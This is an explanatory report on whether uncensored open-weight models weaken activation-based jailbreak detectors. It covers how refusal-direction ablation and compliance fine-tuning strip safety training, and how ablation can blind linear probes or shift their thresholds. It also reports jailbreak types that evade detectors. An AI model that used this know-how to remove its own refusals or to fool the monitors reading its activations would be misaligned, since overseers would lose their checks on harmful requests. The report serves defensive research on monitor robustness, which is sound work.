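# Do uncensored open-weight models change the internal signals that jailbreak detectors read?

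## Uncensored models and the detectors that read activations

An uncensored model is a large language model that someone has altered, or trained from an early stage, to rarely refuse requests. A jailbreak detector is a program that flags requests a model should refuse. Many detectors examine only the words of the request, but some examine the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing those words. Uncensoring changes how the model computes these numbers, so a detector developed on an ordinary model may misread an uncensored copy or may work as before, depending on what the alteration did.

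### How a model comes to refuse, and how it stops

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). At this stage it has no policy about what it will discuss. It may answer a question or continue with more questions, since both occur in ordinary text. To turn it into a chat model, developers train it further on example conversations, some of which show a harmful request and a polite refusal. They then usually adjust it to people's preferences between alternative answers. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a survey of altered models, describes two common methods for this last step. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate reward model on human judgements and uses it to train the language model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the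 preference data. With either method, the tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers of open-weight models publish these weights, so anyone can download and change them.

There are three main ways to make an uncensored model. Some makers tune a pretrained model on conversations from which they have removed the refusals, so that it learns to chat without refusing. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, puts the popular Dolphin models in this group. Other makers take a finished chat model and train it further on compliant answers until it stops refusing. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model this way for less than $200. The third method needs no retraining. Researchers have found a "refusal direction"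 in the space of a model's activations that tracks whether the model is about to refuse. A maker can edit the weights so that the model no longer writes anything along this direction. Makers call this "abliteration", and the result is an ablated model.

These routes could cause different problems for a detector. A model that never went through safety training may never have formed the internal structure that the detector reads. Further tuning could in principle rearrange a chat model's internal representations, or leave them nearly unchanged and alter only its output. Ablation deletes one known direction, so its effect on the detector depends on how much the detector relied on that direction.

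### How many uncensored models there are

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face, the largest public library of open-weight models, for repositories whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with about 43 million recorded downloads. This count overstates the number of distinct uncensored models. The keywords included "roleplay", which may describe a model that is just good at telling stories, and many repositories hold repackaged copies of other people's models. One account that specialises in such copies supplied 1,593 of the repositories.

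In a newer survey, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs tried to separate originals from copies. It found 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026, of which 3,471 are original uncensored models and 8,164 are versions compressed for easier use. The rest are datasets and merges of several models. The figure of 3,471 is the closest to a count of distinct alterations, but it is rough because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked a sample of its decisions by hand. 10a Labs also reports that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, found 11,000 such models by starting from a small set of known examples and using machine learning to find related ones. All three totals are in the thousands, though they cover different periods and count different things.

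Ablation used to require some knowledge of a model's internals, but a tool called Heretic reduces the job to one command. Heretic first appeared in the records in November 2025, and by the first quarter of 2026 it accounted for 54% of new originals. Total output rose from about 89 originals a month before the tool appeared to about 338 a month afterward. Fine-tuned models are still widely used, however. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that relied on uncensored models, and 30% of them ran on the fine-tuned Dolphin family. A detector that worked on only ablated models or only fine-tuned ones would therefore miss many of the models that people make or use. A detector's owner also can't always tell which kind of model he has. The descriptions of 21% of the originals gave no indication of the technique, and the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's tests combined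 ablation with further tuning or with merging.

Sokhansanj tested how well the alterations work by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones, counting both partial and full answers as compliance. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The language model GPT-5 judged the answers, and in a sample of 300, its verdict on whether the model had complied matched Sokhansanj's own 99.7% of the time. Messenger's figure of 74 to 80% for altered models seems to combine results from two versions of the study, since 10a Labs cites 74.1% from the preprint. Individual altered models varied more widely than that, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The unaltered models varied too, and one of them, a reasoning model from DeepSeek, complied with 39% of the prompts.

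The evidence so far suggests that it is hard to make models that resist such changes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including pretrained models, chat models and five variants with published defences built in. They were able to raise every model above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, while each lost at most a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The models were fairly small, with no more than about 8 billion parameters, but preliminary runs on two larger ones gave similar results. Anyone who builds a detector on an open-weight model should expect altered copies of that model to exist, or to be easy to make.

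### Detectors that read text and detectors that read activations

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. It may wrap the request in a role-play, put it into a code or another language, or include false instructions. A jailbreak leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas uncensoring changes them so that a plain request is enough. Only three of Sokhansanj's 50 prompts belonged to the jailbreak category. An uncensored model has little refusal left to bypass, so its operator wants a "jailbreak detector" to flag harmful requests whether or not they are disguised.

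A text classifier can do this without any knowledge of the model that it protects. Llama Guard, from Meta, is a well-known example: a separate language model which takes in a prompt or a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. If the operator replaces the monitored model with an uncensored copy, Llama Guard's verdict on a given prompt stays exactly the same, because neither its own weights nor its input has changed. (Where it also checks answers, it will receive different answers, but it will judge them as it always did.)

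A probe lacks this independence because its input is the monitored model's activations, the numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer. The probe itself is a small classifier, usually a linear one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016 work that used probes to find out what information a network holds and where. Researchers later began using probes as monitors.

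Probes are appealing largely because they add very little computation, since the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than even a small separate classifier. Probes can still be accurate. In a comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters had an F1 score of 86.86 out of 100, while a version of Llama Guard with 8 billion parameters scored 76.85. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The comparison was preliminary, and the larger general-purpose models in it were not tuned to the kind of data used in the test, so it is stronger evidence that probes can compete with larger models than that they outperform them.

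Detectors that read activations differ in what they look for. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) argues that jailbreak prompts leave a consistent mark on internal representations across several model families. The literature review in *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) describes two more specific designs. HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those of refusal phrases. JBShield looks for two concepts, toxic content and jailbreak manipulation, and raises an alarm when both are active. These designs may agree most of the time on an ordinary chat model, which tends to refuse harmful requests. An uncensored model refuses them less often, so uncensoring would probably impair a detector that looks for signs of refusal more than one that looks for signs of harm.

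Only someone who controls the running model can attach a probe to it. The obvious candidate is a host, a company that serves models to customers over the internet. Few hosts knowingly offered uncensored models when Sokhansanj looked in October 2025. OpenRouter, a marketplace for such hosts, listed one among 529. 10a Labs describes another company, Venice.ai, that commissioned an uncensored model and sells access to several. A host may also run an uncensored model without knowing it. According to Messenger, this can happen when a model is mislabeled, a developer picks up an altered copy by accident, or an attacker swaps the weights. A model registry such as Hugging Face might want to read activations for the same reasons. It could run a fixed set of test prompts through each upload and check for the expected difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts.

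Private users are not supervised in this way. Open-weight models run on people's own computers, where the developers cannot see what anyone asks them (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's survey contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware. The probe is separate software, and someone who chose an uncensored model to avoid refusals has no reason to install it, so its reliability hardly matters for private use.

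### What a probe measures

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that sum after a given layer at a given token, a vector of several thousand numbers (4,096 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). A detector's designer must choose which layer and token position to read. Designers usually choose the end of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request. Messenger uses the final token, while Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages over the last eight tokens.

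The simplest way to get a score out of such a vector is the difference of means. Messenger uses 16 pairs of prompts that resemble each other in everything but the harm, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and the same question about a birdhouse. One averages the activations of the harmful prompts, averages those of the harmless ones, and subtracts. The result is an arrow from the harmless cluster to the harmful one. The score of a new prompt is the dot product of its activation with this arrow, which is to say how far along the arrow the prompt lies. A linear probe in general computes

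score = w · x + b,

where x is the activation, w a vector of weights and b a constant. Instead of taking w from the two averages, one can let a standard method such as logistic regression find the weights that best sort a few hundred labelled examples. Either way, the probe registers only movement along w. If an activation shifts at right angles to w, the score stays the same, however large the shift.

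The operator needs a threshold to turn scores into alarms, and normally sets it by how many false alarms are tolerable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for instance, the probes had to refuse no more than 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

Separation describes how well a probe does before anyone has chosen a threshold. Write μ₊ and μ₋ for the mean scores of harmful and harmless prompts and σ₊ and σ₋ for their standard deviations. Then

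separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s, with s = √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2).

A separation of 2 means that the two averages lie two typical spreads apart. Other papers report the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, one figure gives the other. Draw one prompt from each class and subtract the harmless score from the harmful one. The difference is again normal, with mean μ₊ − μ₋ and variance σ₊² + σ₋², which equals 2s². The harmful prompt wins whenever the difference is positive, and so

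AUC = Φ(separation / √2),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Messenger measured a separation of 5.67 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, and 1.38 for an uncensored model of the same family. Dividing by √2 gives 4.01 and 0.98, which correspond to AUCs of almost exactly 1 and about 0.84. An AUC of 0.84 is clearly better than chance, but it means getting about one pair in six wrong. These conversions are approximate because they assume the scores are normally distributed, which sixteen pairs cannot establish, especially in the tails. Messenger's formula, as typeset, can also be read with the division by two outside the square root. On that reading, 1.38 would correspond to an AUC of only about 0.75, while 5.67 would still give more than 0.99.

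### Three ways for a detector to fail

The statement that a detector "works" on an uncensored model combines three claims, and an experiment may support one of them but not the others.

For a detector to work, the altered model must still represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Refitting, which means training a new probe on the altered model's own activations, tests whether it does. Messenger's separations are of this type because he computes a new direction for each model. The figure of 1.38 therefore indicates that the uncensored model has a weak signal of its own at the layer measured. It does not measure how well a probe trained on the chat model would work there.

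That depends on whether the old probe still reads the signal. The altered model may keep its two clusters just as far apart as before but along a different direction. If the new direction is at right angles to the old w, the old probe gives both clusters the same average score and does no better than chance, even though a refitted probe would do very well. Researchers test for this by applying the old probe unchanged to the new model, which is called transfer. Tsatsos notes that if transfer fails, an operator has to collect labelled prompts, extract activations and refit the probe for every new version of a model.

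The old threshold can fail even if the detector still separates harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. In an invented example, harmless prompts score 0 on average on the original model and harmful ones score 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives about 1% false alarms and catches about 95% of the harmful prompts. Suppose uncensoring the model lowers every score by 2 and changes nothing else. The separation is still 4 and the AUC is still above 0.99, so a study that reported only those figures would show no damage, but the detector now catches only about 37% of the harmful prompts. If the scores had risen by 2 instead, about 37% of the harmless prompts would have set off the alarm.

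The remedies differ as well. An operator can correct a displaced threshold with a batch of harmless prompts from the new model. A probe that points in the wrong direction must be refitted on labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts. If the signal is gone from the layer the probe reads, refitting there won't recover it, and the operator must look elsewhere in the model or go back to a text classifier.

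It also matters which model the old detector was trained on, and the term "base model" can obscure this. Tsatsos uses it for the pretrained model, 10a Labs uses it for whatever model was later uncensored, which is usually a finished chat model, and Messenger uses it in both senses. This report calls the model that was uncensored the parent model. A probe trained on a chat parent has learned from activations already shaped by safety training, so it may rely on signs of an upcoming refusal without its designer knowing. A probe trained on the pretrained model had much less refusal signal to rely on. When a chat model is ablated, the parent is that chat model, and an old detector could come from either it or the pretrained model. The parent of a Dolphin-type model is the pretrained model itself. The official chat model is a separate fine-tune of the same pretrained model, so a detector carried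 over from it has to work despite the differences between the two courses of training.

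## What deleting a refusal direction does to a linear detector

A linear probe trained on a chat model may partly rely on signs that the model is about to refuse. Ablation removes the best known of these signs, the refusal direction, with a simple geometric operation, so much of the effect on the probe can be calculated algebraically. The calculation is exact where the direction is removed but less reliable in later layers, because their inputs have changed.

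### Where the refusal direction comes from

The idea goes back to Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), who studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at different layers and token positions, and kept the difference vector that best controlled whether the model refused. The refusal direction, r, is that vector scaled to length one.

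To test whether refusal depends on this direction, Arditi and colleagues erased it from the residual stream at every layer and token, then gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unaltered models refused nearly all of them. With the direction erased, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers, as judged by both a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and a version of Llama Guard. The researchers also added the direction to the activations on 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal. An ablated model has the same erasure built into its weights.

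"Necessary" needs some qualification, because at least some models can still refuse after losing r if something else in the input leads them to. On a different set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated Llama-2 70B gave a harmful answer to 62.9% when it ran without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message). With Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, it gave a harmful answer to 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

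Deleting the refusal direction did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 points. This is encouraging for detectors because it suggests that the activations still hold most of their information. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, on which the same five models lost 1.0 to 3.5 points.

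For a detector, however, the main uncertainty is what r represents. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its effect, and they acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. Their method can't easily separate these, because a chat model refuses most harmful instructions and answers most harmless ones, so the difference between the two groups reflects both the harm in the request and the refusal about to follow. The yoga answer fits either reading. A harm detector could keep working after ablation if r is mostly refusal, but if r is mostly harm, ablation removes the signal the detector was built to find. Later work that measured harmfulness and refusal separately found a low cosine similarity between their directions, which makes it more likely that the detector would still work.

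A probe that reads r can fail even on the unaltered parent model. Arditi and colleagues gave Qwen 1.8B, a small model, harmful instructions followed by a nonsense string that works as a jailbreak. The activations then showed about as little of r as they do for harmless instructions, so a detector based on r would have missed these requests. The experiment covered only one such string and one model.

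### The change in a probe's score

Let h be an activation. The dot product r·h is how far h extends along r, and the deletion subtracts exactly that much:

h′ = h − r(r·h).

Since r has length one, r·h′ = r·h − r·h = 0. Every prompt, harmful or harmless, now has the same value along r, namely zero. A probe with weights w and constant b gives the new activation the score

w·h′ + b = w·h + b − (w·r)(r·h).

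The last term is the whole effect of the deletion. Its first factor, w·r, depends only on the probe. If w, like r, has length one, w·r is the cosine, c, of the angle between the probe and the refusal direction. The second factor depends on the prompt.

If the probe lies along r, then w·h′ is zero for every prompt and the score is always b, so the probe can no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the probe is at right angles to r, then c is zero and no score changes. At angles in between, each prompt's score changes in proportion to how much of r its activation contained, so harmful prompts lose more than harmless ones.

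Real probes can come close to the blind case, because a difference-of-means probe comes from the same subtraction as r. A probe built from the same instructions, at the same layer and token, would be r itself, and ablation would blind it completely. Messenger's probe is also a difference-of-means probe, though he built it from different prompts. Ablation removes one fixed direction from every layer, but the difference between harmful and harmless activations may point a different way at each layer. A probe several layers away from where r was found may therefore have a much smaller c, which would protect it from ablation.

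### A constructed example

As an invented example, suppose activations have only three coordinates. Harmless prompts average (0, 0, 0) and harmful ones average (3, 2, 0). In both classes, the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The refusal direction r is the first axis. The operator builds a difference-of-means probe and scales it to length one, so w = (3, 2, 0)/√13. The operator then sets the threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores.

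On the parent model, harmless prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones √13, or about 3.61, with a standard deviation of 1. The separation is 3.6 and the AUC is 0.99. With a threshold of 1.80, the detector catches 96% of harmful prompts and falsely flags about 4% of harmless ones.

Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero. The harmful average becomes (0, 2, 0), and its score falls to 4/√13, or 1.11. The spread of the scores falls to 2/√13, or 0.55, because variation along the first axis no longer affects them. The separation is now 1.11/0.55 = 2.0 and the AUC is 0.92. But the threshold is still 1.80, well above the new average score for harmful prompts, so the detector catches only 11% of them. False alarms also nearly disappear, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would think the detector had improved.

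Both numbers fall because of c, but at different rates. Write S for the original separation, with the harmless average at the origin and all spreads equal to 1, as in the example. The harmful average then scores S, and it has a component cS along r. The deletion takes away c times that component, which leaves S(1 − c²). The spread of the scores becomes the length of what remains of w once its part along r is gone, which is √(1 − c²). Dividing one by the other gives

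new separation = S√(1 − c²).

Deleting the refusal direction multiplies the separation by √(1 − c²) and the height of the harmful scores by 1 − c². A fixed threshold depends on that height. In the example, c is 3/√13, or 0.83, so the separation falls to 55% of its original value and the height falls to 31%. The table applies the same formulas to other angles, with the original separation held at 3.6 and the threshold at 1.80.

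| Cosine between probe and r | Separation after deletion | AUC | Harmful prompts caught at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 0.99 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 3.1 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 0.70 | 2.6 | 0.97 | 52% |
| 0.83 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.79 | under 0.1% |

At a cosine of 0.70 the probe still ranks prompts nearly as well as before, yet the alarm misses about half the harmful ones.

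The detector raises fewer alarms in this example only because harmless prompts started at zero on the first axis. Deletion moves every prompt to zero along r, from wherever it was. Suppose both clusters had started three units lower on that axis, at (−3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), with the threshold again at the midpoint. Deletion would then raise the harmless scores, and the detector would flag 89% of harmless prompts, even though the separation would still be 2.0. An operator can't predict whether the detector will miss harmful prompts or flag harmless ones without knowing where harmless prompts lie along r in the parent model.

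Resetting the threshold helps, but it doesn't restore the signal that the deletion removed. In the first version of the example, with a new threshold that restores the old false-alarm rate of about 4%, the detector would catch 58% of harmful prompts, compared with 11% at the old threshold and 96% before the deletion.

Refitting the probe would not help here. The ablated averages differ by (0, 2, 0), so a new difference-of-means probe would point along the second axis, which is the only axis the old probe still uses once the first is zero. The same holds whenever the deletion is the only change, because deleting r from the two averages gives the same direction as deleting it from the old probe. A probe fitted by logistic regression may improve with refitting, since its weights also depend on how the activations vary within each class. But if refitting a difference-of-means probe on an ablated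 model improves it a lot, the model must have changed in some way beyond the deletion.

### Later layers recompute

It usually has. The derivation treats an activation as a finished vector from which someone removes one component. In a running model, the next layer takes the altered vector as its input and may compute something different from it. Let f(h) stand for what a layer adds to the residual stream, leaving aside that it also draws on earlier tokens, and let P stand for the deletion. The original model passes on h + f(h), and the ablated one passes on P(h + f(Ph)). The algebra above predicted P(h + f(h)), so it misses the term

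P(f(Ph) − f(h)).

A probe at right angles to r can still be affected by this term. Suppose a middle layer writes along r, and a later layer responds by writing along another direction that the probe reads. Ablating r then removes the probe's signal too. The term could also help the detector if later layers compensate for the loss.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether deleting one refusal direction affects another that is perpendicular to it. They used gradient descent to find a second direction that controls refusal and is exactly perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. Then they ran 128 harmful instructions through the model, deleted one direction, and measured the cosine between the last token's activation and the other direction. In the later layers, this cosine fell whichever direction they deleted.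 Deletion alone would have raised it slightly, because it shortens the activation and leaves the perpendicular part unchanged. The fall must therefore come from what the later layers computed.

The value of c at the probe's layer is therefore only a first estimate of the damage. A probe with a large c will certainly lose the part of its signal that lies along r, but even a probe with a c of zero may lose some signal, probably more if many layers lie between the start of the deletion and the probe. Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter condition, representational independence, which holds when deleting either of two directions leaves the expression of the other unchanged at every layer they examine. A detector's designer could require the same property, but would have to run the ablated model to check it, because the angle between the two vectors isn't enough to establish it.

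### More than one direction

The algebra also assumes that ablation removes refusal by removing one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for other directions that met their stricter condition and found several, each of which could still reduce refusals when deleted. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of them together worked better than deleting the difference-of-means direction. The researchers also found what they call concept cones. A cone contains every direction that can be made by combining a few perpendicular directions without negative weights, and every direction in these cones acts as a refusal direction. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones of up to five dimensions, though the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as its dimension grew.

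Ordinary text input can suppress at least one of the independent directions, which partly answers the objection that an optimiser could find directions the model never uses by itself. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for strings that suppress this direction when added to a harmful prompt, and the strings they found also jailbroke the model 36% of the time. However, their search used target answers produced with the original difference-of-means direction, so it may have missed mechanisms less closely related to that direction.

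In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into 11 categories by why a model might refuse them. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others covered requests that a model should decline or question because they are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. One category held harmless prompts that look dangerous. The team computed a refusal direction for each category in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

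In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were close to parallel, with a cosine of 0.92. The directions for general safety refusals and for incomplete requests had a cosine of only 0.13. These differences are not sampling noise, because directions computed from fresh samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 or more with each other. If anything, the method understates the differences, because nearly all the categories shared one pool of harmless prompts, which makes their directions more similar.

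Joad and colleagues then deleted a single safety-derived direction and counted the remaining refusals. Gemma no longer refused any hate speech or crime prompts, but it still refused 34 to 45% of the prompts in the four categories unrelated to safety. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B mostly refused 28 to 49% in those categories, with lower rates for incomplete requests. Their figures are harder to interpret because the test prompts were ones Gemma had refused before the deletion, and nobody checked that the other two models had refused them as well. Each category had only 47 prompts.

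These leftover refusals are of little use to a harm detector, because an ablated model's refusal to draw a picture is no evidence about dangerous requests. The angles between the safety directions matter more. Each direction is the difference between the model's mean activation on harmful prompts it refused and on harmless prompts it answered, which makes it a difference-of-means probe for one type of harm. In Gemma, the general safety direction had cosines of 0.70 with the hate-speech direction, 0.73 with the crime direction and 0.51 with the direction for unqualified professional advice. If someone deleted the general direction, probes along the other three would keep 72%, 68% and 86% of their separation, according to the formula above. These percentages are calculated from measured angles, not from testing a detector, and they assume equal spread in every direction, which real activations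 don't have. Still, they put these probes in the middle rows of the table, where the ranking is preserved but the old threshold no longer works.

However, when Joad and colleagues added the 11 directions instead of deleting them, nearly all of them, at sufficient strength, made the model refuse almost every request, harmful or not. The refusals differed mainly in style, from apologies about being only a text program to warnings about the law. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into thousands of finer features and found that a core group was active in all the categories, so the directions may be different mixtures of shared features. Since many different directions can each trigger refusal, passing the sufficiency test is little evidence that a direction is unique.

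The shared core would be more convincing if one direction reliably removed refusals of every kind. In the appendix to Joad and colleagues' paper, a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories removed refusals for an average of 35.0% of refused prompts in Qwen, 37.9% in Llama and 45.8% in Gemma. The paper also reports 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1% for this mixture, but the appendix lists those figures under other selections of prompts. Directions from a single category often did far worse, and in Gemma most removed under 5%. Two ablated copies of the same parent model may therefore have lost very different directions, and a detector that works on one may fail on the other.

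### How the parent learned to refuse

The parent model's training adds to this variation. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to teach Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: plain fine-tuning on example answers, training on examples that reason about whether the request is safe before answering, and ORPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They describe all three starting models as base models, though their remarks about Qwen's built-in thinking mode suggest that it may already have had some chat training.

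In all three models, each method changed the difference-of-means direction, and no two methods produced the same one. Plain fine-tuning and ORPO gave the most similar directions. In Gemma, their cosine was about 0.8 in the middle layers and fell to 0.72 in the late ones. Training with reasoning produced the most different direction in every model. ORPO used a different and smaller set of training prompts, so its differences from the other methods may partly reflect the data. The evidence for an effect of reasoning is stronger, because plain fine-tuning and ORPO ended up closer together despite their different data. One possible explanation is that a model trained to reason first has not yet determined whether to refuse by the end of the prompt, where researchers usually take their measurements.

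The training method also changed which layers best separated harmful from harmless prompts. After plain fine-tuning or ORPO, the gap between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, relative to activation size, peaked in the later-middle layers of Llama and Qwen and then declined. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network. Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find the layers that most influenced refusal. These were often later than the layers with the widest gap. In the Gemma model trained by plain fine-tuning, the gap was widest around layers 27 to 31, while layers 37 to 41 had the most influence. In the Qwen model trained with reasoning, the layers with the widest gap were also the most influential.

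Nguyen and colleagues didn't test detectors or ablated models, but their results are relevant to where a probe should go. A designer who picks the layer with the widest gap will often choose one before the layers that do most to produce the refusal. The deletion still affects a probe there because it applies at every layer. But fewer altered layers come before the probe, so the simple algebra should describe it better than a probe near the output.

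## Fine-tuning a chat model to comply: refusal and harmfulness measured apart

Fine-tuning has no formula like the one for ablation, because gradient descent changes whichever weights make compliant answers more likely. The training could weaken the model's representation of harm, its representation of refusal, or the connection from either to its answers. The model would comply in every case, but a detector would perform differently in each, so harm and refusal have to be measured separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) did this with the chat models Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

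### Two positions at the end of a prompt

Before an instruction reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a template, which adds the same few tokens to every prompt to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the template. When they left out the template's tokens, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

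Since harm and refusal usually occur together, Zhao and colleagues collected exceptions for each model, both harmful instructions that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Many of the refused harmless instructions contain an alarming word, such as "sever" in a question about how to sever one's employment. The researchers then checked whether each exception lay closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions or to the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

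At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful instructions grouped with the other harmful ones, and refused harmless instructions grouped with the other harmless ones. At the end of the template, both kinds of exception grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues tested every position from two tokens before the end of the instruction to the end of the template. The last instruction token was the only one where both kinds grouped by harm in all three models.

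The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the same difference for refused and accepted instructions, taken at the end of the template. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions averages about 0.1. For comparison, new instructions had an average cosine with the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused them and −0.14 when it accepted them. By the ablation formula, a probe with a cosine of 0.1 to a deleted direction would lose only about 0.5% of its separation, before any effects from later layers.

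Newer models show the split too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found it at the same two token positions in five model families, and extended their analysis to models with about 70 billion parameters. They also found that the split varies by layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. A designer who wants to measure harmfulness separately from refusal therefore has to choose the layer as well as the token.

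### The reply inversion task

Clusters and cosine similarities show that a direction tracks harm, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the activations of harmless instructions, a technique called steering. In Llama 3, both directions caused refusals, up to 94% of the time for harmfulness and 100% for refusal. These refusals don't distinguish the two directions, because a model that represents a request as harmful will also refuse it.

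The researchers then designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After the instruction, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. "Certainly" also typically begins a compliant answer, and "No" a refusal. A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while one that represents refusal should push it towards "No".

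Qwen2 normally answers "No" when the instruction is harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". When the instruction was harmful, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other models gave similar results, though Llama 3 needed a differently worded question.

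This counts as causal evidence because the prompt stayed the same and only the activations changed. If the two directions were estimates of the same thing, adding either would have moved the answer the same way. However, the comparison is flawed because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the question and the template. The refusal direction could therefore have pushed the answer itself towards "No". They did this because adding the refusal direction to the instruction alone had almost no effect. That result supports their conclusion, since adding the harmfulness direction to those same tokens did change the model's judgement.

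### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. At each layer it compares the activation at the last instruction token, h, with the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters, m₊ and m₋. The harmfulness score is the average over all L layers of the difference between two cosine similarities:

score = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, m₊) − cos(h, m₋)].

Latent Guard flags an instruction if the score is positive. It is closely related to an ordinary linear probe. A cosine is the dot product of two vectors after each has been scaled to length one, so a single layer's term equals

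(h/|h|) · (m₊/|m₊| − m₋/|m₋|).

This is a linear probe on the rescaled activation, with no constant term and a threshold of zero. The clusters came from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

The main comparison was between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3, a text classifier with 8 billion parameters. The test used prompts that the monitored model had handled wrongly: successful jailbreaks, other harmful requests it had accepted, and harmless requests it had refused. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each detector classified correctly, with Latent Guard first.

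| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with a nonsense suffix | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Jailbreaks with a role-play or similar template | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |
| Harmful requests the model accepted | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |

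Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in eleven of the fifteen comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. Its worst loss was on template jailbreaks of Qwen2, where it caught 53.5% and Llama Guard caught 91.4%. Persuasion was hard for both detectors. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes makes the harmfulness score itself negative, so the signal Latent Guard needs is missing. Chua and colleagues similarly found that the harmfulness signal in the prompt was lower under PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request, and under an attack that hides the request in code.

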